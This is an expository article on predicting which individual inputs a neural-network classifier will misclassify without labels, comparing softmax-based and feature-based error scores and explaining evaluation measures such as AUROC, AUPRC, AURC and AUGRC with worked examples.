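# Predicting which individual inputs a classifier will get wrong, without labels, from its internal representation

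## The task and what "without labels" means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers measure how often it errs by running it on test inputs that people have labelled with the correct answers and comparing its predictions with those labels. Once the classifier is in use, new inputs arrive without labels, so nobody can check its predictions this way. Error prediction, also called misclassification detection or failure prediction, is the task of scoring each input by how likely the classifier is to get it wrong, before anyone knows the correct answer.

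The usual score is calculated from the class probabilities that a classifier outputs with its prediction. To produce those probabilities, a neural network first computes hundreds of other numbers, which are its internal representation of the input. Researchers disagree about whether this representation contains any information about errors that the probabilities lack. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, combined the probabilities with a distance between representations and detected errors less well than with the probabilities alone. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, added a different distance and detected errors better, especially on photographs unlike the training data.

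### One image, from pixels to a decision

One example is Gogulapati's classifier, a ResNet-18 (a standard image network with about 11 million adjustable weights) trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The layers before the last turn an image x into a feature vector h(x) of 512 numbers. The last layer is linear. It multiplies h(x) by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives ten logits, one per class.

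z = W h(x) + b

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, all positive and adding up to one.

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The prediction ŷ is the class with the largest probability. If y is the true label, the error indicator is

e = 1[ŷ ≠ y]

which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Everything up to ŷ is available while the classifier is in use. The error indicator is not, because it depends on y. An error score s(x) stands in for it: a number that anyone can compute without y, and that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

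As an invented example, suppose the image shows a dog, and the network gives a logit of 4.0 to "cat", 3.5 to "dog" and 0 to each of the other eight classes. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 57% for cat, 35% for dog and about 1% for each of the rest. The network predicts "cat", which is wrong, so e = 1, though nobody knows it yet. The simplest error score is one minus the largest probability, here 0.43. If the operator accepts predictions only when the score is at most 0.20, this image goes to a person, who sees a dog and corrects the answer.

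If the logit for "cat" rises to 7, its probability climbs to 96%, the error score drops to 0.04, and the system accepts the wrong answer. Confident errors like this are the main reason to look further inside the network. Two images can both get a 96% probability for "cat" even though one has a feature vector among those of the training cats and the other has one far from all of them. A score based only on the largest probability is the same for both images, but a score computed from h(x) can distinguish them, which is useful if the classifier is in fact wrong more often on the distant images.

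### Where labels come in

No error score needs the label of the input it judges. The scores differ in what labels somebody needed beforehand.

Some methods need no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. The obvious example is softmax confidence, the largest class probability. Another is ensemble disagreement. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) describes a version in which developers train several networks from different random starting points and measure uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. Input perturbation methods, which alter the image slightly and check whether the output changes, also need no further labels.

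Others use the training labels a second time, to build a reference set. Shin and Kim run the training images through the trained network, discard those it gets wrong, and store part of each remaining image's feature vector by class. When the network classifies a new image as "cat", they measure how far it lies from the stored cats. This procedure uses the labels both to sort the images by class and to remove the mistakes. A reference set that pooled every training image regardless of class would need no labels. The method requires no new labels, but it does require the training data, which a user who has only downloaded the network may not have.

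The remaining scores need held-out labels, meaning labelled inputs on which the classifier did not train. Probes, which are small models that learn to predict errors from the network's activations, need them, and so does fusion if the weight given to each score has to be learned. Training data won't work because a model needs examples of errors to learn to recognise them, and a network that has fitted its training data makes hardly any errors on it. Even when training labels are wrong, the network's predictions tend to match them. In experiments in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), networks had fitted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Held-out errors are not plentiful either. The classifier got 76 wrong out of the 1,000 labelled images that Gogulapati set aside for fitting the fusion.

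| Family of error scores | Computed from | Labels needed beyond training the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence and relatives | logits or probabilities | none |
| Ensemble disagreement | predictions of several networks | none |
| Input perturbation | change in output when the input changes | none |
| Distance to a reference set | feature vector | usually the training labels again |
| Probe | activations from one or more layers | held-out labels |
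| Fusion with learned weights | two or more error scores | held-out labels |

The table gives the usual case, but individual methods depart from it. Gogulapati's reference set came from 1,000 held-out images, 931 of which the network had classified correctly, so that distance score did use held-out labels. Shin and Kim's method combines softmax confidence with a reference set from the training data, using a single fusion weight tuned on labelled validation images. Choosing the threshold can also require labels, whatever the score. Gogulapati kept another 1,000 labelled images just for that purpose.

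The terms "training-free" and "label-free" don't reliably show whether a method needs labels. Shin and Kim call their method "training-free" and train no further network, but they do use validation labels. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, call their error score "label-free". It measures how much a fake-speech detector's output moves when one adds a term for each of ten other speakers. The score needs no labels at the time of use, but they report choosing the size of that term by comparing scores for right and wrong predictions on a labelled development set. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) uses "label-free" for scores that find corrupted training examples without consulting the label attached to each example. To know whether a method is usable with no new labels, a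 reader has to check how each number in it was set.

### Questions that look the same

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is unusual compared with the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how this differs from predicting errors, using an imaginary classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unusual, but the classifier may well label it correctly as an ape. The classifier may also mistake an ordinary ape, half hidden behind a branch, for a bear. In that case, a detector that flags only the unfamiliar ape correctly identifies the outlier but is wrong about both images as an error predictor.

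Measurements also show that the same score on the same network can be good at detecting errors and poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested softmax confidence on both problems. One of the networks labels words by part of speech and was trained on Wall Street Journal text. Its softmax confidence was lower for a random wrong prediction than for a random correct one 96% of the time. It was lower for a random weblog word than for a random newspaper word only 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Weblog prose is unusually close to newspaper prose, so this is a hard case for outlier detection.

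A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this is independent of how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every input 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Another classifier, equally accurate, might give 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two values catches every error. Real networks can lean towards this second pattern. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network for handwritten digits gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, which is far too high, yet its softmax confidence was lower for a random wrong answer than for a random right one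 97% of the time.

Estimating a classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled dataset means estimating how many of its predictions are wrong, but not which ones. A hospital might learn that a classifier is right on about 80% of its 10,000 new scans, which would help it decide whether to keep using the classifier. It still wouldn't know which 2,000 or so patients to call back. A classifier that reported 80% confidence on every scan would give the hospital the right total but no way to rank the scans by how likely they are to be misclassified. An error score could also rank all 2,000 wrong predictions ahead of the 8,000 right ones without showing where in the list the errors stop.

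Finding wrong labels in training data is the related task most easily confused with error prediction, because the two use many of the same tools. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) takes feature vectors from inside a trained network, models each class as a multidimensional Gaussian distribution, and flags images whose features fit another class better than their own label. This is close to an error score, but each image comes with a label, and the method checks whether that label is wrong. For example, a network that has memorised a training photograph of a cat labelled "dog" predicts "dog", so the prediction matches the label and e = 0, even though the label is wrong. This is why simply comparing predictions with labels found almost no wrong labels in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. A score that compares the given label with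 a proposed alternative found between 31 and 72% of the wrong labels in the same comparison.

Wrong labels still matter for error prediction, because e is only as accurate as the recorded y. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 labelled documents and finds frequent labelling mistakes that run in the same direction in all three parts of the data. A model trained on such labels learns the mistaken convention and applies it confidently. When it repeats these mistakes on the test part, its predictions count as correct, so an error score that flagged them would be penalized.

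### From the reject option to deep networks

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than deep learning. Jaeger and colleagues trace it to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the optimal rule for declining. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, with c smaller than 1. If the most probable class for an input has probability P, the expected loss is 1 − P for answering and c for rejecting, so the system should answer when P is greater than 1 − c and reject when it is smaller. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2, where the system answers once either class passes 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Chow also showed that the error rate of such a system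 follows from its reject function, which describes how the share of rejected inputs changes with the threshold. One can measure that share without labels.

Chow's rule assumes the true probability of each class given the input, but a network's softmax outputs are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* argues that the rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

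If softmax outputs were the true probabilities, one minus the largest of them would be the exact chance of error for that input, and no other score could rank errors better on average, whatever part of the network it came from. The feature vector can therefore help only where the softmax estimates are wrong in a way that the feature vector reveals. Theory does not establish how often that happens in trained networks.

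El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized the reject option in 2010 as selective classification. Their framework describes a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to deep networks. They ranked inputs by softmax confidence and chose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the risk.

In between, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set the task for deep networks in roughly its present form. They asked whether one can predict that a trained classifier will get a particular held-out example wrong, and they proposed standard datasets and measures for comparing methods. They offered softmax confidence as a baseline. It was lower for a random wrong prediction than for a random correct one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, and 82% on film reviews. They also built a detector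 with an extra component that reconstructs the input, and it beat the baseline on some tasks but not on others.

Many proposals followed, but researchers did not test them all against each other. Jaeger and colleagues identified four research fields with the same stated aim (misclassification detection, selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification), each with its own tests and competing methods. Even three closely related methods for learning a confidence score had never been compared with one another. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues ran methods from all four fields on common data, and the 2016 baseline performed best overall.

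## How the quality of an error score is measured

Researchers judge an error score by how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones on labelled test data. Several measures summarize this separation as a single number. They sometimes rank two scores differently, so a result can depend on the measure as much as on the method.

### Ten predictions, most suspect first

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two of them wrong. An error score puts the ten in order, from the most suspect to the least, and the wrong ones land in first and fourth place:

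wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right, right, right

Among all pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, error AUROC is the share in which the wrong one has the higher error score. If ten predictions are ranked from highest to lowest error score and the two wrong ones are first and fourth, they form 16 pairs with the eight right ones. The first ranks above all eight right predictions and the fourth ranks above six, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A tie counts as half a pair. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right predictions flagged by mistake at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

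The false positive rate at 95% recall uses one point on that curve. Recall is the share of errors that a threshold catches. The measure is the share of right predictions flagged at the highest threshold that catches at least 95% of the errors. With only two errors, that means catching both, which requires flagging the top four predictions. Two of those four are among the eight right predictions, so the false positive rate is 25%. This measure depends entirely on the errors that are hardest to find. Here, that is the error ranked fourth, and the other error could be anywhere in the top three without changing the result.

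Error AUPRC uses precision, the share of flagged predictions that really are wrong. Most software computes it as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each error in the ranked list. The first error is ranked first, where precision is 1/1, and the second is ranked fourth, where it is 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. On a large test set, a random ordering would score about the base error rate, which is 0.2 here.

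An operator who uses the score accepts the least suspect predictions and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. Generalized risk, in the last row of this table, is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of predictions, ten.

| Predictions accepted | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
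|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Generalized risk | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Gogulapati computes it as the plain mean of the selective risks after one accepted prediction, two, three and so on up to all N:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ, where Rₖ is the error rate among the k least suspect predictions

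For the ten predictions this is (1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.058. A random order would give 0.2 on average.

Even a perfect error score can't bring AURC to zero, because at full coverage the operator accepts every error. If both wrong predictions were at the top of the list, AURC would be (1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.031. Excess AURC is AURC minus this minimum, here 0.058 − 0.031 = 0.027.

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed it as a replacement for AURC. Joining the points in the table with straight lines (the trapezium rule) gives an area of 0.04. They also derive a formula that links it to AUROC and to the classifier's accuracy, acc:

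AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For the example this is 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, which matches. The first term comes from wrong predictions ranked as safer than correct ones. The second remains even when the ranking is perfect, and only a more accurate classifier can reduce it. Twice the AUGRC is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and ranked as safer than the correct one.

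### AUPRC and the base error rate

Suppose the same classifier is run on a set of easier inputs, with the same two errors but ten right predictions for each one in the list above. AUROC is still 0.875, because 140 of 160 pairs are in the correct order. But the second error now has 20 right predictions ahead of it instead of two, so precision at that point drops from 2/4 to 2/22. Average precision falls from 0.75 to 0.55, even though the score separates wrong predictions from right ones as well as before.

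*LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) uses AUPRC because errors are rare and the measure concentrates on them. If 100 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, a threshold that catches 95 of the errors and flags 5% of the correct predictions looks excellent on the ROC curve. But that 5% is 495 predictions, so only about one in six of the predictions flagged for review is wrong. AUPRC takes this proportion into account, unlike AUROC.

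Comparing AUPRC values across datasets causes problems. Beigelman and Freiman tested an error predictor that uses several layers of an image network. One of their baselines was entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads its probability over the classes. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the rest are calculated from those.

| Test set | Error rate | AUPRC of entropy | AUPRC divided by error rate | Highest possible ratio | Share of the gap between chance and 1 |
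|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.3% | 0.577 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.9% | 0.397 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 0.35 |
| Places365 | 44.5% | 0.704 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.47 |

Entropy has its highest raw AUPRC on Places365 and its lowest on CIFAR-100. Dividing AUPRC by the error rate, which is the chance level, reverses the order. This ratio is also hard to compare across datasets, because AUPRC cannot exceed 1 and the ratio's maximum therefore depends on the error rate. On Places365, even a perfect score would reach only 2.2 times chance. Measured by the fraction of the distance from chance to perfection that it covers, entropy does equally well on ImageNet and Places365 and worse on CIFAR-100. These figures can be used to compare scores for the same dataset and classifier, but they don't settle which dataset entropy works best on.

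In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when language models call software tools incorrectly. To compare probes on different models, they divide AUPRC by the base error rate. The ceiling on this ratio matters for the comparison because it depends on the error rate. It is 20 for a model that errs 5% of the time, but only 5 for one that errs 20% of the time.

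The choice of positive class can also mislead. Some papers treat right predictions as the positive class. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this raises average precision, since most predictions of a usable classifier are right. In the ten-prediction example, the same order gives 0.75 with errors as positives and 0.97 with right predictions as positives, but chance is now 0.8. The false positive rate at 95% recall also changes, from 25% to 50%, because keeping all eight right predictions means accepting one of the two errors. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

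Out-of-distribution detection often uses the reversed convention, with ordinary inputs as the positives. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), for example, does this in its out-of-distribution experiments. A reader who compares an AUPRC from that literature with one from error prediction may be comparing opposite quantities.

### Scores attached to different classifiers

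In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue against comparing error AUROC or AUPRC between different models. Each classifier makes different mistakes, so the detection task changes with the model, and some models' errors may be easier to detect than others'. This problem usually doesn't arise in out-of-distribution detection, because whether an image comes from the training distribution doesn't depend on the model.

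The ten predictions show how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose a second classifier gets the same error scores on the same inputs but also misclassifies the inputs ranked second and third, so that its four errors are ranked first to fourth.

| Measure | First classifier, 2 errors | Second classifier, 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Error AUROC (higher is better) | 0.875 | 1 |
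| Average precision (higher is better) | 0.75 | 1 |
| False positive rate at 95% recall (lower is better) | 25% | 0 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.113 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Doubling the classifier's errors made the error score perfect on four measures. Only AURC and AUGRC got worse, because they also count the classifier's errors. Jaeger and colleagues describe the same effect during training. Average precision with errors as positives tends to be highest at the start, when the network gets many inputs wrong.

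Yeats and colleagues, by contrast, call AUROC reliable for comparing models because it does not depend on how common errors are. In the example above, AUROC did stay the same when an easier stream of inputs increased the number of right predictions. But this holds only if the right and wrong predictions each keep the same distribution of scores. A different model gets different inputs wrong, so there is no reason to expect those distributions to stay the same. Ashukha and colleagues have the stronger argument, because an AUROC gap between two models may come from the score or from the kind of errors each model makes, and AUROC alone can't separate the two.

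Comparing the AUROCs of two error scores is fair when both are tested on the same errors. This is true of softmax confidence and a distance computed from a trained network's feature vector, because computing the distance doesn't change the network's predictions. Ensembles and methods that alter training do change the predictions. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, report both the error rate and the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence picks out errors (higher is better), so changes in accuracy and error detection can be seen separately. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 100 networks had a lower error rate than the average single network (26.3% against 30.4%) and a higher ratio (75.0 against 72.5). A Prior Network, a single network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, also made fewer errors than the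 ordinary network (28.0%), but was worse at detecting them, with a ratio of only 63.7.

Ashukha and colleagues also warn against comparing models' accuracy above a fixed confidence, such as 90%, because one model may be that confident on half its inputs and another on a tenth. They recommend comparing models at the same share of rejected inputs, which gives the accuracy-rejection curve. This curve contains the same information as the risk-coverage curve, since accuracy is one minus risk and the share rejected is one minus coverage.

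### The argument over AURC

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for evaluating methods that detect classifier failures. They wanted to compare methods that change the classifier with methods that don't. Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately would require someone to choose how to weigh them, whereas AURC reflects both in a single number.

AUROC and AURC can rank the same two methods differently, as they did with ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a simpler method that averages softmax confidence over several runs with random parts of the network switched off (dropout). But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the simpler method had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 0.0670 against 0.0727 on CIFAR-100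 and a very small lead on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet's users would therefore have accepted more errors, even though it was better at finding them.

Two years later, Traub and three of the same four authors argued against AURC because it averages selective risk over all thresholds. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, which is the right figure to give a patient whose scan the system accepted. But when it is averaged, a single error in a safe-looking prediction can raise the curve over a wide range of thresholds. If the safest-looking prediction is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and 25% as correct predictions are added.

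*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on a large test set, AURC is the average of the errors after multiplying each by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions that look at least as suspect as that one. In AUGRC, the weight is G. An error that looks safer than 90% of predictions is accepted at every coverage from 10% to 100%, so its AUGRC weight is 0.9.

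| Share of predictions that look at least as suspect as the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

AURC and AUGRC give nearly the same weight to errors that look suspicious, but they differ on the errors that look safest. When an error moves from looking safer than 90% of inputs to looking safer than 99.9%, its contribution to AURC triples, while its contribution to AUGRC rises by 11%.

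This can reverse a comparison. Suppose two new scores rank ten predictions, again with two errors, from most to least likely to be wrong. Score A puts one error first and the other last, while score B puts them sixth and seventh. A gets half the pairs in order (AUROC 0.5), while B gets only six of 16 (0.375), which is worse than guessing. Yet B looks much better on AURC, where lower is better, with 0.194 against 0.303 for A. On AUGRC, where lower is also better, A is ahead with 0.10 against 0.12, which agrees with AUROC.

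On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method that had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and the four that looked safest produced the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, which stretch to a coverage of about 27%. The safest-looking errors of both methods were on images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore penalize a score most heavily for mistakes in the test data.

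Traub and colleagues then compared 13 scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. The order under each measure held up across 500 random resamples of the test data, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of measure therefore matters, but these results don't establish that AUGRC's order is the right one. That depends on what the operator needs. An operator who accepts only the safest-looking tenth of predictions has good reason to care a great deal about errors among them. Those errors matter much less to an operator who accepts 90%, so AURC, which gives them most of its weight, is a poor fit for that use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only part of the range of acceptance rates when an application rules out the rest.

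For a fixed classifier, AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC. Accuracy is constant, so the formula makes AUGRC a linear function of AUROC, and the two always rank scores in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of when to trust systems that diagnose rare diseases, checked the formula on its own runs and found agreement to within 0.00001. It therefore reports AUROC and draws no further conclusion from AUGRC. Most tests of whether the feature vector contains information that softmax confidence lacks also keep the classifier fixed, so AUROC and AUGRC will rank the scores identically in those tests. AURC may rank them differently, and if it does, the difference probably lies in the errors that look safest.

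Papers still use excess AURC despite the dispute, usually to judge the score separately from the classifier's errors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which matches molecules to their mass spectra, explains that a model with many errors gets a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong perfectly. It divides excess AURC by the difference in AURC between a random order and a perfect one, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On this scale, the ten predictions get 0.16.

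The subtraction shows how much room for improvement is left. It does not change how scores rank on a single classifier, because it lowers every AURC by the same amount. It also does not remove the effect of accuracy when comparing classifiers, as Traub and colleagues point out, citing two earlier studies. For example, a random score has an excess AURC of about 0.18 when the classifier is 80% accurate and about 0.05 when it is 95% accurate. Dividing the excess by that of a random score sets perfect ranking to 0 and random ranking to 1 at any accuracy, but the errors ranked as safest still carry heavy weight.

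### What a sound report contains

The first figures to report are the classifier's accuracy, the number of test predictions, and the number of errors among them. The number of errors limits how precisely the score's quality can be measured. Yeats and colleagues had 750 tool-calling tasks per model and kept 30% of them for testing. They analysed only models with more than 80% accuracy, so each AUROC was calculated from fewer than about 45 errors. They acknowledge that their AUPRC figures may be noisy for the rarer kinds of error.

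*B-CARE* (2026) is a good model for the rest. It predicts errors in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something, and compares its method with 13 others across four benchmarks and three classifiers. AUROC is its main measure, with errors as the positive class. It adds AUPRC together with the base error rate, AURC, excess AURC, and the share of all errors that a reviewer would catch by checking a given share of the most suspect predictions. (In the ten-prediction example, checking the top 20% catches one error of the two.)

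To compare two scores, *B-CARE* draws 10,000 random resamples of the test examples and computes both scores' results on each one. This paired bootstrap shows how much the difference between the results depends on which examples are in the test set. Separate error bars for each score would obscure much of this dependence, because a resample with many hard examples tends to lower both results.

Researchers also have to state how they handle tied scores. The *B-CARE* score takes only seven values, from −3 to 3, so many inputs tie. Softmax confidences that the computer rounds to exactly 1 also tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that one widely used AURC program broke ties by the order of the examples, which added noise. Gogulapati avoids this by averaging the risk over all possible orders within a tied group.

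AURC should also be reported with its exact method of calculation, because the method changes the value. The mean of the ten selective risks gave 0.058, while the trapezium rule from 10 to 100% coverage gives 0.048, or 0.053 after dividing by the width of the range. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) states that it uses the last of these. It also warns that pooling predictions from its five rounds of training and testing can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five separate values, because each round rescales its probabilities differently.

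*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result about predicting a language model's wrong answers, but the earlier paper did not document how it computed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Some of its figures suggested that the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, but its best possible AURC of 0.068 did not fit, since a perfect score over that range would get about 0.01. The reproduction therefore had to compute everything twice, once up to 73.7% coverage and once over the full range. The earlier paper's broad claim failed both times, but for one combination of model and dataset, the claimed advantage appeared only with the shorter range.

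All the measures so far treat every error alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC and excess AURC cannot distinguish two systems whose errors fall at the same positions in the ranking, even if the errors ranked safest are trivial in one system and dangerous in the other. The same is true of any measure that uses only the sequence of right and wrong answers, including AUROC and AUGRC. When some errors are worse than others, an evaluation has to include their severity. Risk-coverage curves can use graded errors. For example, *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) computes AURC for outlines of brain tumours by setting each outline's error to one minus its Dice score, which measures how well it overlaps the true outline.

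Readers who want to use a score also need its selective risk at a few practical coverages. Gogulapati reports it at 50, 70, 80 and 90%. A summary of the whole curve can rank one score higher even when another does better at the operating point a reader will use. *One Score, Two Decisions* includes a test on linking terms in text to database entries. In that test, the margin between the top candidates did better over the whole curve, but the raw score was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point. The paper treats that gap as unresolved and bases its claim for this test on AUROC alone.

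## Scores computed from the output layer

Many error scores use only the logits or the softmax probabilities. They take almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces these numbers. A score that uses hidden layers is worth computing only if it predicts errors better than these scores do.

### The formulas

In this table, p₁ and p₂ are an input's two largest probabilities, z₁ and z₂ are the matching logits, and sums run over all classes.

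| Score | Formula (higher means more suspect) | Labelled held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 − p₁ | not needed |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | not needed |
| Probability margin | 1 − (p₁ − p₂) | not needed |
| Logit margin | −(z₁ − z₂) | not needed |
| Maximum logit | −z₁ | not needed |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | not needed |
| DOCTOR | 1 − Σₖ pₖ² | only for optional tuning |
| Relative uncertainty | Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ | needed to learn the weights dᵢⱼ |

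Softmax confidence does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Entropy depends on the full distribution, and the two margins compare the top class only with the runner-up. With two classes, these four scores always rank inputs in the same order. With ten classes, the rankings can differ, though often only slightly. On Gogulapati's test images, the rank correlation between softmax confidence and entropy rounds to 1.000.

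The maximum logit and energy scores omit the step in which softmax divides by the total. Energy is a smoothed version of the maximum logit, and the two are almost equal when one logit is far above the rest. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of detecting distribution shift in tabular data, describes energy as the counterpart of softmax confidence without the softmax.

DOCTOR (Granese and co-authors, 2021) has two versions. The one in the table is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the softmax output differ. The other uses (1 − p₁)/p₁, which orders inputs exactly as softmax confidence does. Cattelan and Silva point out this equivalence in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), and suspect that Granese and co-authors reported different results for this version and softmax confidence because they tried only a limited number of thresholds.

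Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, extend DOCTOR by giving each pair of classes its own weight. Some confusions are much more common than others. Gogulapati's network called 67 dogs cats and 66 cats dogs, while its next most common mistake, calling a cat a bird, occurred 28 times. Probability split between cat and dog is therefore a stronger warning than the same split between cat and lorry. The weights come from labelled held-out predictions:

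dᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, λ · mean of pᵢpⱼ over wrong predictions − (1 − λ) · mean of pᵢpⱼ over right predictions)

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and dᵢᵢ is 0. A pair of classes gets a high weight if both tend to have substantial probability when the classifier is wrong but not when it is right. If every pair has a weight of 1, the result is DOCTOR.

### Two images, two orders

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives a simple case in which these scores disagree. A classifier predicts the same class for two images, with probabilities (.60, .39, .01) for image A and (.55, .23, .22) for image B. Softmax confidence is higher for A, but the margin is wider for B. The remaining rows below apply the other formulas. Relative uncertainty is computed with invented weights of 1 for the pair of top two classes and 0.1 for the other pairs.

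| Error score | Image A | Image B | More suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 1.00 | B |
| DOCTOR | 0.49 | 0.60 | B |
| Probability margin | 0.79 | 0.68 | A |
| Relative uncertainty | 0.47 | 0.29 | A |

If the softmax probabilities were accurate, softmax confidence would correctly rank inputs by how likely they are to be misclassified. The margin can rank them better only when the probabilities are inaccurate, for instance because the network gives too much probability to very unlikely classes.

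### Why overconfidence does little harm to the ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced softmax confidence as the baseline for this task in 2016, but they warned against taking the probabilities literally. Their digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%, and all their classifiers were quite confident even when they were wrong.

| Task | Error rate | Error AUROC | Error AUPRC | Average confidence when wrong |
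|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 66% |
| Film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 74% |
| Newsgroup topics (15) | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.51 | 71% |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 69% |

Error AUROC is still high because it depends only on the order of the inputs' confidence scores. Overconfidence worsens this ranking only if it is so much greater for some inputs that they rank above inputs the classifier is more likely to get right.

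The values are also fairly easy to correct afterwards. In *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019) sorted an ImageNet classifier's predictions into bins by softmax confidence and replaced the confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that were right. This share ranged from 99.5% in the most confident bin to 21% in the least confident. On separate images, the corrected confidences were off by an average of only 0.69 percentage points. The procedure requires labelled data, for which they used half of the test set.

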